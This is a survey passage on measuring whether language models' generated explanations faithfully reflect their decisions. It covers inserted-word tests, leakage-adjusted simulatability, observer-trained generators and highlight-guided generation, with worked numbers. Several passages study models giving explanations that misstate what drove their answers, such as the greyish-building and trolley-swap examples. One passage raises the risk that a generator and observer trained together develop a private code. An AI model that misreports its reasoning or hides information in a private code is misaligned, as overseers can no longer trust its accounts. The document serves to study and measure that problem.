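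The inserted-word test never did so, on any of four tasks with either of two models. However, a yes-or-no test often gives both explanations the same verdict, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. When they changed four other tests to continuous scores, the results improved greatly, often to around 0.5, about what breaking the ties at random would achieve. More seriously, none of the seven kinds of test they tried beat chance across all tasks and models. But the edits did not always work, particularly in a task about capital cities, so some of the supposedly faithful explanations may not have been faithful.

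### From a count to a correlation

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) keep the inserted words but change the scoring. They point out that a model could pass the original test every time by copying the whole input into its explanation, which would be a danger if researchers trained models to pass the test. The original yes-or-no scoring also counts a change in a label's probability from 49% to 51%, because it can change the prediction, but may miss a change from 1% to 49%.

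They measure the effect of an insertion by the total variation distance between the label probabilities before (*P*) and after (*Q*):

$$I = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

With two labels, *I* is 0.02 for the change from 49% to 51% and 0.48 for the change from 1% to 49%. *M* is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. The new score is the correlation between *I* and *M* over many insertions.

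Suppose four inserted words have effects of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. A model that mentions only the first two gets a correlation of 0.96, while one that mentions all four gets no credit because it doesn't distinguish the influential words from the others.

Siegel and colleagues applied both scores to Llama 2 models prompted with 20 examples that included human explanations. When the 70-billion-parameter model wrote its label first, ECQA had the lowest failure rate on the original test (24.1%, against 29.3% on e-SNLI and 70.0% on ComVE) but also the lowest correlation (0.083, against 0.411 on e-SNLI and 0.172 on ComVE). ECQA explanations tend to be long and to repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words had any effect.

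This casts doubt on comparisons between datasets in the earlier T5 results. The e-SNLI workers had to reuse at least half of the words they highlighted, and a model that learned to do the same would be more likely to repeat an inserted word by chance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still reports the original count for e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA.

The correlation has a weakness of its own, which Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) describe in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. Let *h* be the share of prediction-changing insertions that the explanations mention, *f* the share of other insertions that they mention, and *k* the ratio of prediction-changing insertions to others. If we record only whether the prediction changed, the correlation is

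$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(h - f)}{\sqrt{(kh + f)\,\big(k(1-h) + 1 - f\big)}}$$

For a model with *h* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, the correlation is 0.60 if half of all insertions change the prediction (*k* = 1). On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the predictions of Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the largest models in the study. At that rate, the same *h* and *f* give a correlation of only 0.17. A low score may therefore mean that insertions rarely changed the prediction, and short explanations have an advantage because they mention fewer irrelevant words.

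In the 2025 study, Siegel and colleagues therefore treat the explanation as a detector of influential words. They ask a model for explanations of different lengths, plot *h* against *f* for each length, and measure the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to effects and 1 if the explanations pick out the influential words perfectly. It doesn't depend on how rare those words are. Within each family of models, larger ones scored higher. Parcalabescu and Frank had found no clear effect of size, but they used 100 examples per task, whereas Siegel and colleagues used 20,000 insertions per dataset and 75 models.

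Larger models may do better partly because of the tasks. Siegel and colleagues note that on common-sense questions, an accurate model's real reasons probably don't conflict with the reasons people find plausible. A model that imitates human explanations would then produce fairly faithful ones, even if its explanations had no link to its decisions.

Even a large model can still write an explanation that leaves out what changed its label. One e-SNLI premise describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that an older man is outdoors. Qwen 2.5 72B gave neutral a probability of 99.8%. When the experimenters changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it gave entailment a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. People who explain why a man is outdoors have no reason to mention the colour of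 a building, so a model that imitates them is unlikely to mention it either.

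## Training explanations to help an observer predict the model

The explanation loss rewards a generator for writing what a person wrote, even if a reader learns nothing about the model from the text. Hase and colleagues measured how much an explanation helps a second network, the observer, predict the model's output, and then added that measurement to the training loss. The measurement revealed large differences between designs that did not show up in BLEU scores, but training on it brought little improvement.

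### Four designs

All the models start from T5-Base, so differences in their scores should come from their design rather than their size. The generator works from either the input alone or the input and a label. The explanation then serves either as extra training text for a joint model or as part of the classifier's input in a pipeline.

| Design | Generator receives | Use of the explanation | Similar earlier system |
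|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, without label | Input | Extra training text | – |
| Joint, with label | Input and predicted label | Extra training text | PredictAndExplain, WT5 |
| Pipeline, one explanation | Input | Classifier input | CAGE |
| Pipeline, one explanation per label | Input and each possible label | Classifier input | NILE |

The joint models use the weighted joint loss from PredictAndExplain, with α = 0.5. Hase and colleagues chose this weight based on label accuracy, as Camburu and colleagues had. A word at the start of the input determines whether the network predicts or explains. In the joint model without the label, the generator therefore has no information about which label the network predicted.

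In the last design, the classifier reads the input once for each possible answer *a*, together with the explanation for that answer. If $s_a$ is this combined text, the probability of an answer is

$$P(a) = \frac{p(a \mid s_a)}{\sum_{b} p(b \mid s_b)}$$

Training raises this probability for the correct answer. The design resembles NILE's Independent rule, but it lacks the negative explanations that made NILE's processor less likely to ignore the text.

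None of the four designs changed label accuracy significantly. The largest drop was 2.10 percentage points, on CoS-E.

### The leakage-adjusted score

The observer is another T5-Base. It is trained on the task model's predictions, right or wrong, because it is meant to predict the model rather than solve the task. *REV* (2022) points out that Wiegreffe and colleagues' quality score, by contrast, uses the gold label and does not account for leakage.

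Hase and colleagues need the observer to make predictions from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. They train a single network for all three by randomly deleting the input or the explanation from some training examples. Without these deletions, the observer relied too heavily on explanations and did worse when given only the input than a network trained only on inputs. This would have made the explanations look more helpful than they were.

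If the observer can predict the label from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. Let $b_i$ be 1 if the observer is right about example *i* when it has both the input and the explanation, and let $a_i$ be 1 if it is right from the input alone. For a group *g* of $n_g$ examples, the gain is

$$G_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}(b_i - a_i)$$

The leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) is the plain average of the gains for the two groups:

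$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. In those 80 cases, seeing the explanation raises the observer's correct predictions from 70 to 78, a gain of 10 percentage points (8/80). In the other 20, it lowers them from 12 to 8, a loss of 20 points (4/20). The observer's overall accuracy rises from 82% to 86%, but the adjusted score weights the two groups equally, so it is (10 − 20)/2 = −5 points.

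Each non-leaking example in this calculation counts four times as much as a leaking one. On e-SNLI, where about 97% of human explanations leak, it would count about 32 times as much, and half of the score would depend on about 3% of the data.

The "non-leaking" group includes explanations that point to the wrong answer, as well as those that give a reason without naming the answer. For example, one CoS-E question asks when people buy more products, and the options are "economic boom", "disagreements" and "being able to use". The correct answer is "economic boom", but the human explanation reads "being able to use". The observer predicted the answer correctly from the question alone but incorrectly with the explanation, so this example scores −1 in the non-leaking group.

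### What the scores showed

The table gives LAS in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, and the observer's accuracy when it has both the input and the explanation. For human explanations, the observer predicts the human label. The SNLI models trained on 10% of the training pairs to save time, and the CoS-E results are for version 1.0.

| Explanations | SNLI, LAS | SNLI, observer accuracy (%) | CoS-E, LAS | CoS-E, observer accuracy (%) |
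|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.36 | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 90.11 |
| Joint, without label | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.72 | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 81.05 |
| Joint, with label | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97 | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 92.31 |
| Pipeline, one explanation | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 82.21 |
| Pipeline, one per label | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.84 | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 88.53 |

BLEU scores would not have shown most of the difference between the models. On SNLI, the four models' BLEU scores are all between 19.4 and 20.9, while their adjusted scores span more than 22 points.

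The joint model that generates explanations without being given its label scored lowest on both datasets. Hase and colleagues attribute this to its non-leaking explanations, which tended to mislead the observer. One would expect this fault from the plain joint loss, and giving the generator the label largely prevents it.

The pipeline with one explanation per label scored about as well as people did. Hase and colleagues caution that its explanations are similar to human ones in their effect on the observer's accuracy, but not in every respect.

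The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they account only for the choice of test examples. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything with two other random seeds, the joint model without the label scored −5.55 and −4.66 on SNLI, compared with −15.83 originally. It was still the worst design, but by a much smaller margin. The score for human explanations on SNLI ranged from 1.68 to 5.34, even though only the observer had changed.

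Replacing the T5-Base observer with RoBERTa-Large changed the result further. Human explanations on SNLI then scored −1.09 ± 2.69, so it isn't clear that they help at all. On CoS-E, human explanations scored between 14.73 and 16.16 across seeds, which is much stronger evidence that they helped T5.

### People as observers and as judges

To check whether T5 was a reasonable substitute for a person, three of the researchers acted as the observer on 600 examples. They predicted labels from the input, the explanation or both, and none of them saw the same example in more than one of these conditions. Their judgements of leakage correlated with T5's at 0.53, and their scores for individual examples (−1, 0 or 1) correlated with T5's at 0.29.

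The second correlation is rather low for a measure meant as a proxy for human observers. In 159 cases, the explanation corrected T5's prediction. It corrected the human observer's prediction in only 50 of these cases and made no difference in 104, often because the person could already predict the label from the input.

People also found leaks that T5 missed. The researchers could guess the label from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 classed as non-leaking. This may be partly because, on CoS-E, tuning had reduced the observer's training on explanations alone to zero. These errors matter because the non-leaking group makes up half of the score.

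Hase and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to rate explanations for 200 examples from each dataset on a five-point scale. The ratings had no clear relationship with LAS. The best predictor of a rating was whether the observer could guess the label from the explanation alone. When it could, ratings were 0.21 points higher on CoS-E and 0.27 points higher on SNLI, with the observer's other two predictions held constant.

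The instructions may have encouraged this, since workers had to rate how well an explanation supported the answer, not whether it was true. An explanation that names the answer will almost always seem to support it. Narang and colleagues asked a very similar question about WT5, so leakage may account for some of the high acceptance rates there too.

### What the adjustment leaves in

Putting leaking explanations in their own group limits their weight in the average, but they still get full credit within that group. Suppose the observer is right 60% of the time from the input alone, and every leaking explanation states the answer. With these explanations, the observer is right every time, so the leaking group gains 40 points even though its explanations give no reasons.

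Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found this problem on ECQA, the later set of explanations for the CoS-E questions. Bare statements of the answer had a LAS of 0.506 (on a scale from −1 to 1), sentences that merely combined the question with the answer had 0.425, and the human explanations had 0.365. On a set of yes-or-no questions, LAS was undefined for the bare statements because all of them leaked, which left the non-leaking group empty.

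A nearly empty group can be worse than an empty one because it still produces a number. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) warn in *Evaluating Explanations* that LAS can be high when all but one explanation leak. If the remaining explanation corrects the observer, the gain for its group is 100 points, which adds 50 points to LAS.

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, deliberately produced bad explanations by hiding part of the generator's input. They used a version of e-SNLI with photographs as premises. A generator given only the label, without the photograph or hypothesis, had a LAS of 0.068, compared with 0.047 when given all its inputs. The difference is small, but a measure of explanation quality should clearly favour the generator with all its inputs. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, tested other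 existing measures of whether an explanation matches the predicted label. None met all three of the paper's basic requirements, which included sensitivity to changes in the explanation's meaning.

Jiang and colleagues try to remove the leak. A small classifier finds the words that reveal the label, and a T5 model rewrites those words to suit each possible label in turn. They then train the observer on all the versions and penalize it for relying on anything that differs between them. On ECQA, human explanations scored 1.30 on their metric, compared with 0.325 for the combined sentences and 0.025 for the bare statements. But the metric measures how much support an explanation adds for a label, not why a classifier predicted that label.

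Pruthi and colleagues instead give the observer, which they call a student, explanations only during training. At test time it must predict the model's output for new inputs without them, so an explanation that only encodes the label of its own example does not help. They tested this with highlights in film reviews. One trivial method highlighted the first tenth of the words in every positive review and the next tenth in every negative one. An observer given these highlights at test time could identify every label from them, but students who had them only in training did no better overall than students with no highlights.

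### Adding the observer to the loss

LAS counts right and wrong predictions, so it has no gradient to train on. Hase and colleagues replaced the counts with probabilities and trained the joint models and the observer together, in what they describe as a game between two agents. The task model keeps its label and explanation losses and gains a third term:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{label}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{explanation}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{observer}}$$

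For an input *x*, a predicted label $\hat y$ and a generated explanation $\hat e$, the new term is

$$L_{\text{observer}} = -\beta \log p(\hat y \mid x, \hat e) + (1-\beta)\log p(\hat y \mid \hat e)$$

averaged over the examples. Both probabilities come from the observer. The first part rewards the task model when an observer with the input and the explanation predicts its label. The second part penalises it when the explanation alone is enough.

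Unlike the bird reward, Hase and colleagues' new term uses the predicted label. It affects only the explanations, so it does not train the task model to change its predictions to suit the observer. GEF's loss could encourage such changes.

The value of β decides how much leakage the loss tolerates. Hase and colleagues used 0.8 for CoS-E. An explanation that states the label brings both probabilities close to 1, and the term is then about 0. Suppose a better explanation gives the predicted label a probability of 0.9 with the input and 0.4 without it. The term is

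$$0.8 \times 0.105 - 0.2 \times 0.916 \approx -0.10$$

This is below 0, so the better explanation has the lower loss. But if the probability with the input were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the term would be about +0.10, and simply stating the label would give a lower loss. On SNLI, β was 0.9, and even the first explanation would have a slightly higher loss than simply stating the label. The penalty on leakage was therefore quite weak.

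The penalty also has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability goes to negative infinity as the probability approaches zero. If the probability without the input is 0.01, the second part contributes −0.92, so the loss is lower for text that would badly mislead a reader who had only the explanation. The observer's training counteracts this, since the observer can learn to interpret misleading text correctly.

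The generated words again block the gradient, and Hase and colleagues tried two ways around this. The relaxed-gradient version uses the same approximate gradient as Latcinnik and Berant's system, without the random noise. The other version uses REINFORCE, as the bird system did, with the reward

$$r = \beta\, p(\hat y \mid x, \hat e) - (1-\beta)\, p(\hat y \mid \hat e)$$

and the loss $-r \log p(\hat e \mid x, \hat y)$ for the model that explains with its label. Here β was 0.8 on both datasets, so a bare statement of the label still earns 0.6 out of a possible 0.8.

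The two versions also weighted the losses differently. The relaxed-gradient version weighted the label loss at 0.35, the explanation loss at 0.15 and the observer term at 0.5. The REINFORCE version weighted the observer term at 0.95 and the other two at 0.025 each, so human explanations had little influence on the generated text.

| Joint model and dataset | LAS before | Relaxed gradient | REINFORCE |
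|---|---|---|---|
| Without label, SNLI | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −10.08 ± 1.72 | −10.80 ± 1.51 |
| Without label, CoS-E | −7.07 ± 3.59 | −6.32 ± 3.27 | −5.04 ± 3.55 |
| With label, SNLI | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 3.03 ± 4.72 | −0.61 ± 0.45 |
| With label, CoS-E | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 3.08 ± 3.79 | −9.15 ± 2.95 |

Only one of the four changes under the relaxed gradient, the rise from −15.83 to −10.08, was statistically significant. Even that may be due to chance in training, because the same model reached −5.55 and −4.66 with other random seeds and no observer term, and Hase and colleagues ran the game with only one seed.

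The game reduced leakage. For the joint model with the label on CoS-E, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.58% to 75.21%. The observer also predicted this model less accurately overall, with accuracy falling from 92.31% to 87.68%, even though the model's adjusted score rose.

Hase and colleagues found training with REINFORCE unstable and advise caution about its results. The explanations also became less similar to human-written ones, with BLEU falling from 19.41 to 9.83 for the joint model with the label on SNLI.

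This drift matters because the observer trains alongside the generator, so the two could develop a private code. Hendricks and colleagues froze their sentence classifier to prevent this, but in Hase and colleagues' game only the explanation loss discourages it. Training a new observer for the final evaluation does not rule out a private code, because the new observer also learns from the model's own explanations and predictions, unlike a person reading the same text.

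### Does helping an observer make an explanation faithful?

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an explanation is unfaithful if someone who applies it reaches different decisions from the model. Researchers can test this by asking people to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) similarly treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model.

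On this view, when the joint model without the label leads an observer to the wrong prediction, its explanation has probably misdescribed the decision. But an accurate explanation can also confuse a weak observer. For example, "Filter 2 has a high activation" might be perfectly faithful but help no one.

A successful test is much weaker evidence, at least when the observer predicts the output for the same input that the explanation describes. For example, the earlier classifier labels the swing pair neutral because of a telltale word, but explains that "child" does not imply "daughter". An observer who was leaning towards entailment now correctly predicts neutral, so the false explanation gets full credit. No adjustment for leakage would fix this, because the explanation gives a real reason for the neutral label, though not the one the classifier used.

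Later tests partly support this objection. The pipeline with one explanation per label had the highest LAS of the four designs on both datasets. But the same design had the highest failure rate on two of three datasets when Atanasova and colleagues tested similar T5 models by inserting words that changed their predictions.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject user performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how it works. Their example concerns people who use a model's answers, but it also applies to people who predict them. On a yes-or-no question, an observer who knows the right answer and sees highlighted punctuation can work out the model's answer.

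Another problem is that language models used as observers may not need the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models examples of a classifier's predictions, some with explanations, and asked them to predict its output for new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of these texts, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, observers given only the class names and a description of the task, with no examples, scored above 70%. They must therefore have repeated at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding highlights, free-text rationales or descriptions of the classifier's internal concepts changed the observers' predictions only slightly.

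Hiding the class names stopped the observer from simply solving the task, but the best "explanation" was then one that named the class, for instance by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". The observers saw explanations only for the learning examples, a precaution Pruthi and colleagues also took, but still picked up the hidden names from them. Poché and colleagues used observers with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

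Prediction is a better test of faithfulness when the observer has to predict the output for a different, related input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests 18 language models this way on real records, such as descriptions of patients. The observer knows the model's answer for one patient and predicts its answer for another who differs in at most two respects. An explanation that correctly identifies the first patient's age as decisive helps if the second patient is much younger, whereas one that only repeats the first answer gives the observer no new information.

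The paper reports the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalised simulatability gain is 6/20, or 30%. The 18 models had gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. A gain of 100% wasn't possible because models don't always give the same answer twice, but this explains only part of the shortfall. Qwen3-32B had a gain of 35.6%, but the paper estimates that 77.8% was possible.

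These gains might come from any sensible explanation and not from a true account of the model. The researchers tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that an outsider lacks. But the substitutes achieved about 90% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from reasons another model could give without access to the one being explained.

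Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observer models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that it should not intervene when the number of deaths is equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An observer asked to predict only the first choice would have found the explanation helpful.

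## Generating explanations from the input words the classifier relies on

An explanation can help an observer predict a classifier's output and still give the wrong reason for it. Some researchers therefore estimate which input words or image regions affected the prediction, then have the generator write its explanation from those. The generator still learns how to phrase an explanation from the human-written rationales, while the estimate is meant to control what the explanation mentions.

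### Matching the objects behind an answer

In *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, Wu and Mooney (2018) built a system that answers questions about photographs. An existing model divides each photograph into at most 80 objects, and an answering network assigns a weight to each object and predicts an answer. They trained this network first and then froze it. A separate LSTM generator writes the explanation from the question, the predicted answer and the weighted objects.

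The generator could still write about objects that hardly affected the answer. To discourage this, Wu and Mooney use Grad-CAM, which estimates from gradients how much each object contributes to an output. Their faithfulness score, $S_f$, is the cosine similarity between the objects' contributions to the predicted answer's score and their contributions to the explanation's log probability. CC-SHAP later used cosine similarity between contributions as a test.

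Suppose a surfer, a surfboard and a wave contribute 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to the answer "surfing". An explanation with contributions of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 scores 0.98 by cosine similarity, while one with contributions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.25.

During training, Wu and Mooney discard human explanations that score below 0.3 and all explanations for questions the network answers wrongly. About 15,000 of the 29,459 explanations remain. They say collecting faithful human explanations directly is infeasible because annotators would have to base them on the network's weighted features. The filter instead keeps existing explanations that happen to fit what the network did.

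The loss for the remaining explanations is

$$L = L_{\text{explanation}} + L_{\text{source}} + (1 - S_f)$$

The source loss trains the generator to base words like "surfboard" on the image and words like "the" on the preceding text. The last loss term encourages the explanation to depend on the same objects as the answer.

| Training data and loss | BLEU-4 | Average $S_f$ | Match with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
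| 15,000 random explanations | 24.1 | 0.38 | 0.601 |
| Filtered explanations | 24.7 | 0.45 | 0.651 |
| Filtered explanations, with the $1 - S_f$ term | 25.1 | 0.56 | 0.705 |

The rise in $S_f$ is expected because training targeted it. LIME provides a more independent check by hiding random objects, rerunning the answering network and estimating which objects mattered. The last column measures how closely the two most influential objects resemble objects linked to words in the explanation. Linking more objects can raise this score but never lower it, so part of the gain could come from explanations that mention more things.

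The loss also has a weakness that CER's coherence loss shares. During training, $S_f$ is computed on the human-written sentence, so the generator can raise $S_f$ by using the surfer's features to predict the word "wave". The generator would then rely internally on the same objects as the answer does, but its words might not name them.

### From selected words to background knowledge

In *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2021) let the selected words affect the label as well. Their system, RExC, first selects words from the input. A frozen language model trained on everyday facts then generates statements about those words, and RExC selects the relevant ones. A generator writes an explanation from these statements and the input. Finally, a classifier predicts the label from the input and the generator's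 internal representation of the explanation.

In one sentence pair, RExC selected "men", "people", "bicycle race" and "riding bikes". The knowledge model supplied the facts that men are people and that a bicycle race requires bikes, which support the label "entailment".

No human highlights guide the selection. RExC gives each input word a variable $z_i$ between 0 and 1, and each fact a similar variable $k_j$. It draws these variables from a distribution that can produce exactly 0 or 1 but still provides a gradient. The two parts of the objective are

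$$L_1 = -\mathcal{E}_1 + \lambda_0 \sum_i z_i + \lambda_1 \sum_i |z_i - z_{i+1}|$$

$$L_2 = -\mathcal{E}_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_j k_j$$

and training minimises $\alpha L_1 + (1-\alpha)L_2$. Each $\mathcal{E}$ is a lower bound on the log probability of the gold label and gold rationale, so $-\mathcal{E}$ stands in for the joint loss. The sums of $z_i$ and $k_j$ penalise selecting many words or facts. The remaining term favours adjacent words. Selecting "bicycle race" in the middle of a sentence adds 2 to that sum, while selecting two separate words adds 4.

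Majumder and colleagues removed each selection step in turn. For each dataset, annotators rated 250 explanations of correct predictions, and the table gives their average rating out of 100.

| Version | e-SNLI accuracy (%) | e-SNLI rating | CoS-E accuracy (%) | CoS-E rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RExC | 92.9 | 94.9 | 83.6 | 87.4 |
| Without fact selection | 92.8 | 92.8 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Without word selection | 92.3 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 66.7 |
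| Without either | 92.2 | 82.9 | 80.8 | 65.9 |
| Human explanations | – | 98.1 | – | 84.8 |

Selecting words makes the explanations clearly better and accuracy slightly higher. When Majumder and colleagues trained RExC only on labels, without gold rationales, and used the selected facts as the explanation, it still scored 88.3 on e-SNLI, compared with 85.3 for WT5.

RExC also passed the noise and attribution tests that Wiegreffe and colleagues had applied to T5. In another test, Majumder and colleagues deleted the selected words from e-SNLI and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 45 percentage points, compared with 11 for random words. When they kept only the selected words, accuracy fell by 8 points, compared with 31 when they kept only random words.

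The selected words therefore contain most of the information needed for the label. But because the model was retrained, these results don't show that the original RExC relied on those words. Its classifier still receives the whole input and could take a shortcut, as CAGE's could. The explanation loss also helps train the selector, so the selector may choose some words because they help reproduce the human sentence rather than because they matter to the label.

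Majumder and colleagues added noise to the selected facts, and the labels and explanations became unstable at similar noise levels. The label therefore depends to some extent on the representations of those facts. Replacing the facts with ones selected for another example would better test whether their content matters, as Kumar and Talukdar did with NILE's explanations.

### Encoding highlights as a graph

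Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, published in final form in 2025, take the highlights from a trained classifier. Their method, G-TEx, has four steps:

1. Train a T5 or BART model to predict labels only.
2. Find the attention head (a component that weighs words against one another) that matters most to the predicted label, and use its weights to score the input. G-TEx can score single words, pairs of words from the two parts of the input, or pairs of longer phrases.
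3. Build a graph with a node for every word. For single words or word pairs, keep the top-scoring 30% and connect them. For phrases, connect the words within and between the paired phrases.
4. Insert a graph layer three quarters of the way through the encoder of a second model, and train that model to write the label and explanation.

If $h_v$ is the vector for word *v* and $N(v)$ is the set of words connected to it, the main version of the graph layer computes

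$$h_v' = \sigma\!\left(W\left[h_v \,;\, \operatorname{mean}_{u \in N(v)} h_u\right]\right)$$

The semicolon means that the two vectors are joined, *W* is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. If an edge connects "child" and "daughter", each word's new vector includes information about the other word. The later encoder layers process these vectors, and the decoder generates the explanation from the result.

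The loss is the same as WT5's, except that the model also receives the graph. The loss does not reward the generator for mentioning highlighted words.

### What the 12.18% measures

Yuan and colleagues report that G-TEx improves faithfulness by up to 12.18%. This figure is a percentage-point difference from the inserted-word test with random adjectives. For BART on ComVE, the share of all inputs with at least one failure fell from 70.50% to 58.32%, a relative reduction of about 17%.

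The table shows this result and four others. "All inputs" is the failure rate among all test inputs, and "changed inputs" is the rate among those whose prediction changed. Each cell gives the rate for the same model without highlights, then with G-TEx.

| Model and dataset | Highlights | All inputs (%) | Changed inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, ComVE | Single words | 70.50 → 58.32 | 91.09 → 87.91 |
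| T5, ComVE | Single words | 68.96 → 57.48 | 92.37 → 90.53 |
| T5, ComVE | Phrase pairs | 68.96 → 76.39 | 92.37 → 89.64 |
| T5, e-SNLI | Phrase pairs | 17.68 → 10.08 | 47.70 → 33.25 |
| BART, e-SNLI | Phrase pairs | 22.52 → 14.64 | 57.71 → 45.17 |

Most of the 12.18 points came from more stable predictions rather than better explanations. Insertions changed the prediction for about 77% of inputs without highlights and 66% with G-TEx (the first rate divided by the second). This difference alone would have lowered the overall failure rate by about 10 points. When the prediction did change, the explanation still omitted the inserted word in nearly nine out of ten cases.

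Phrase pairs and word pairs (76.94%) both made T5's overall rate on ComVE worse. Yuan and colleagues report p-values below 0.05 for all their comparisons and interpret them as significant improvements, but these two results are worse, not better. They suggest that pairs are less useful on ComVE because the first part of every input is the same question.

The e-SNLI results are better evidence, since the failure rate among changed inputs fell by 12 to 14 points. However, a weak baseline may exaggerate this gain, because the T5-large model without highlights predicted only 84.50% of e-SNLI labels correctly, while Wiegreffe and colleagues got 90.81% from the much smaller T5-Base. A T5 model that received the same phrase pairs as extra input text is a fairer comparison. Its accuracy was 88.92%, and its failure rate among changed inputs was 42.86%, so the graph still seems to help.

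On the third dataset, ECQA, T5's failure rate among changed inputs fell by at most 5.9 points, from 49.34% to 43.42%. With BART, every method failed on all changed inputs.

The generated text also became slightly more similar to human explanations on e-SNLI, where T5's BLEU score rose from 15.4 to between 16.3 and 16.4. Three doctoral students rated T5's explanations on a seven-point scale, and the average for overall quality was 6.28 without highlights and between 6.06 and 6.37 with them.

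### Giving the important words back to the model

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) uses important input words to revise explanations without any training. A language model answers a question and explains its answer. It then receives a list of the five input words that mattered most to the answer and rewrites the explanation, up to three times.

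They tried three ways of making the list: attention weights, Integrated Gradients (a gradient-based attribution method), and asking the model which words were important. In a fourth version, the model criticised its explanation in ordinary sentences instead. The table gives the failure rate among changed inputs in the inserted-word test, averaged over three datasets and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

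| Feedback | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 54.81 |
| Criticism in sentences | 47.58 |
| Words the model named | 37.23 |
| Integrated Gradients | 36.30 |
| Attention | 36.02 |

The explanations also grew longer with each rewrite, and a longer explanation is more likely to mention an inserted word by chance. Length can't account for the whole improvement, though, because criticism written in sentences produced the longest explanations but a much smaller gain.

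Copying is a more serious concern. The list for an altered input may include the inserted word, and the model can pass the test by repeating it. That is reasonable if the attribution method correctly found the word's influence, but a list of five words chosen at random from a 20-word input would include the inserted word a quarter of the time. Siegel and colleagues' correlation would be a better measure here because it gives no credit for mentioning every word regardless of its effect.

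Wang and Atanasova compare their failure rates with G-TEx's, for example 18.21% against 33.25% on e-SNLI, but acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. The two papers also count failures differently. Wang and Atanasova count each altered input separately, while the G-TEx paper counts an original input as a failure if any of up to 16 insertions exposes an omission. This makes G-TEx's rates higher even for equally good explanations. The 87.17% that Wang and Atanasova list for G-TEx on ComVE is also the score that Yuan and colleagues' appendix gives for a baseline without highlights.

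### Are the highlights right about the model?

If the attribution method picks the wrong words, a generator that follows it will produce a misleading explanation. G-TEx has another problem because its highlights come from the label-only model, while a second model makes the final prediction. The two models may rely on different words even when they agree on the label.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis by one of G-TEx's developers, reports that masking the highlighted words affected T5's e-SNLI predictions more than masking the same number of random words (3.81 versus 2.56 on the thesis's measure). The difference was smaller for phrase pairs (4.82 versus 4.19). The highlights are therefore better than chance, but running G-TEx with a random graph would show how much its results depend on them.

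In other experiments in the thesis, attention and Integrated Gradients were of little use for telling whether a language model had taken its answer from the supplied text or from memory. The thesis concludes that this may limit their use as a basis for explanations, and that gaps in the highlights can carry over into the generated explanation.

Wang and Atanasova found that asking the model which words were important worked almost as well as measuring their importance. They interpret this as a sign that models can identify the important parts of their own reasoning, but the model might instead be naming words that any reader would consider important. Giving it a list of important words written by a different model would help distinguish these possibilities.

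### Whether the generator follows them, and how a word mattered

A generator may also fail to use good highlights. CLUE, a fact-checking system in the same thesis, explains why a language model is uncertain about a claim, using pairs of phrases that agree or conflict. One version only lists the pairs in the prompt, while the other also steers the model's attention towards them as it writes. Steering made the explanations more faithful, as measured by a version of Siegel and colleagues' correlation, but people found the prompt-only explanations more helpful. The thesis suggests that the phrases are too fragmentary and leave out context readers need.

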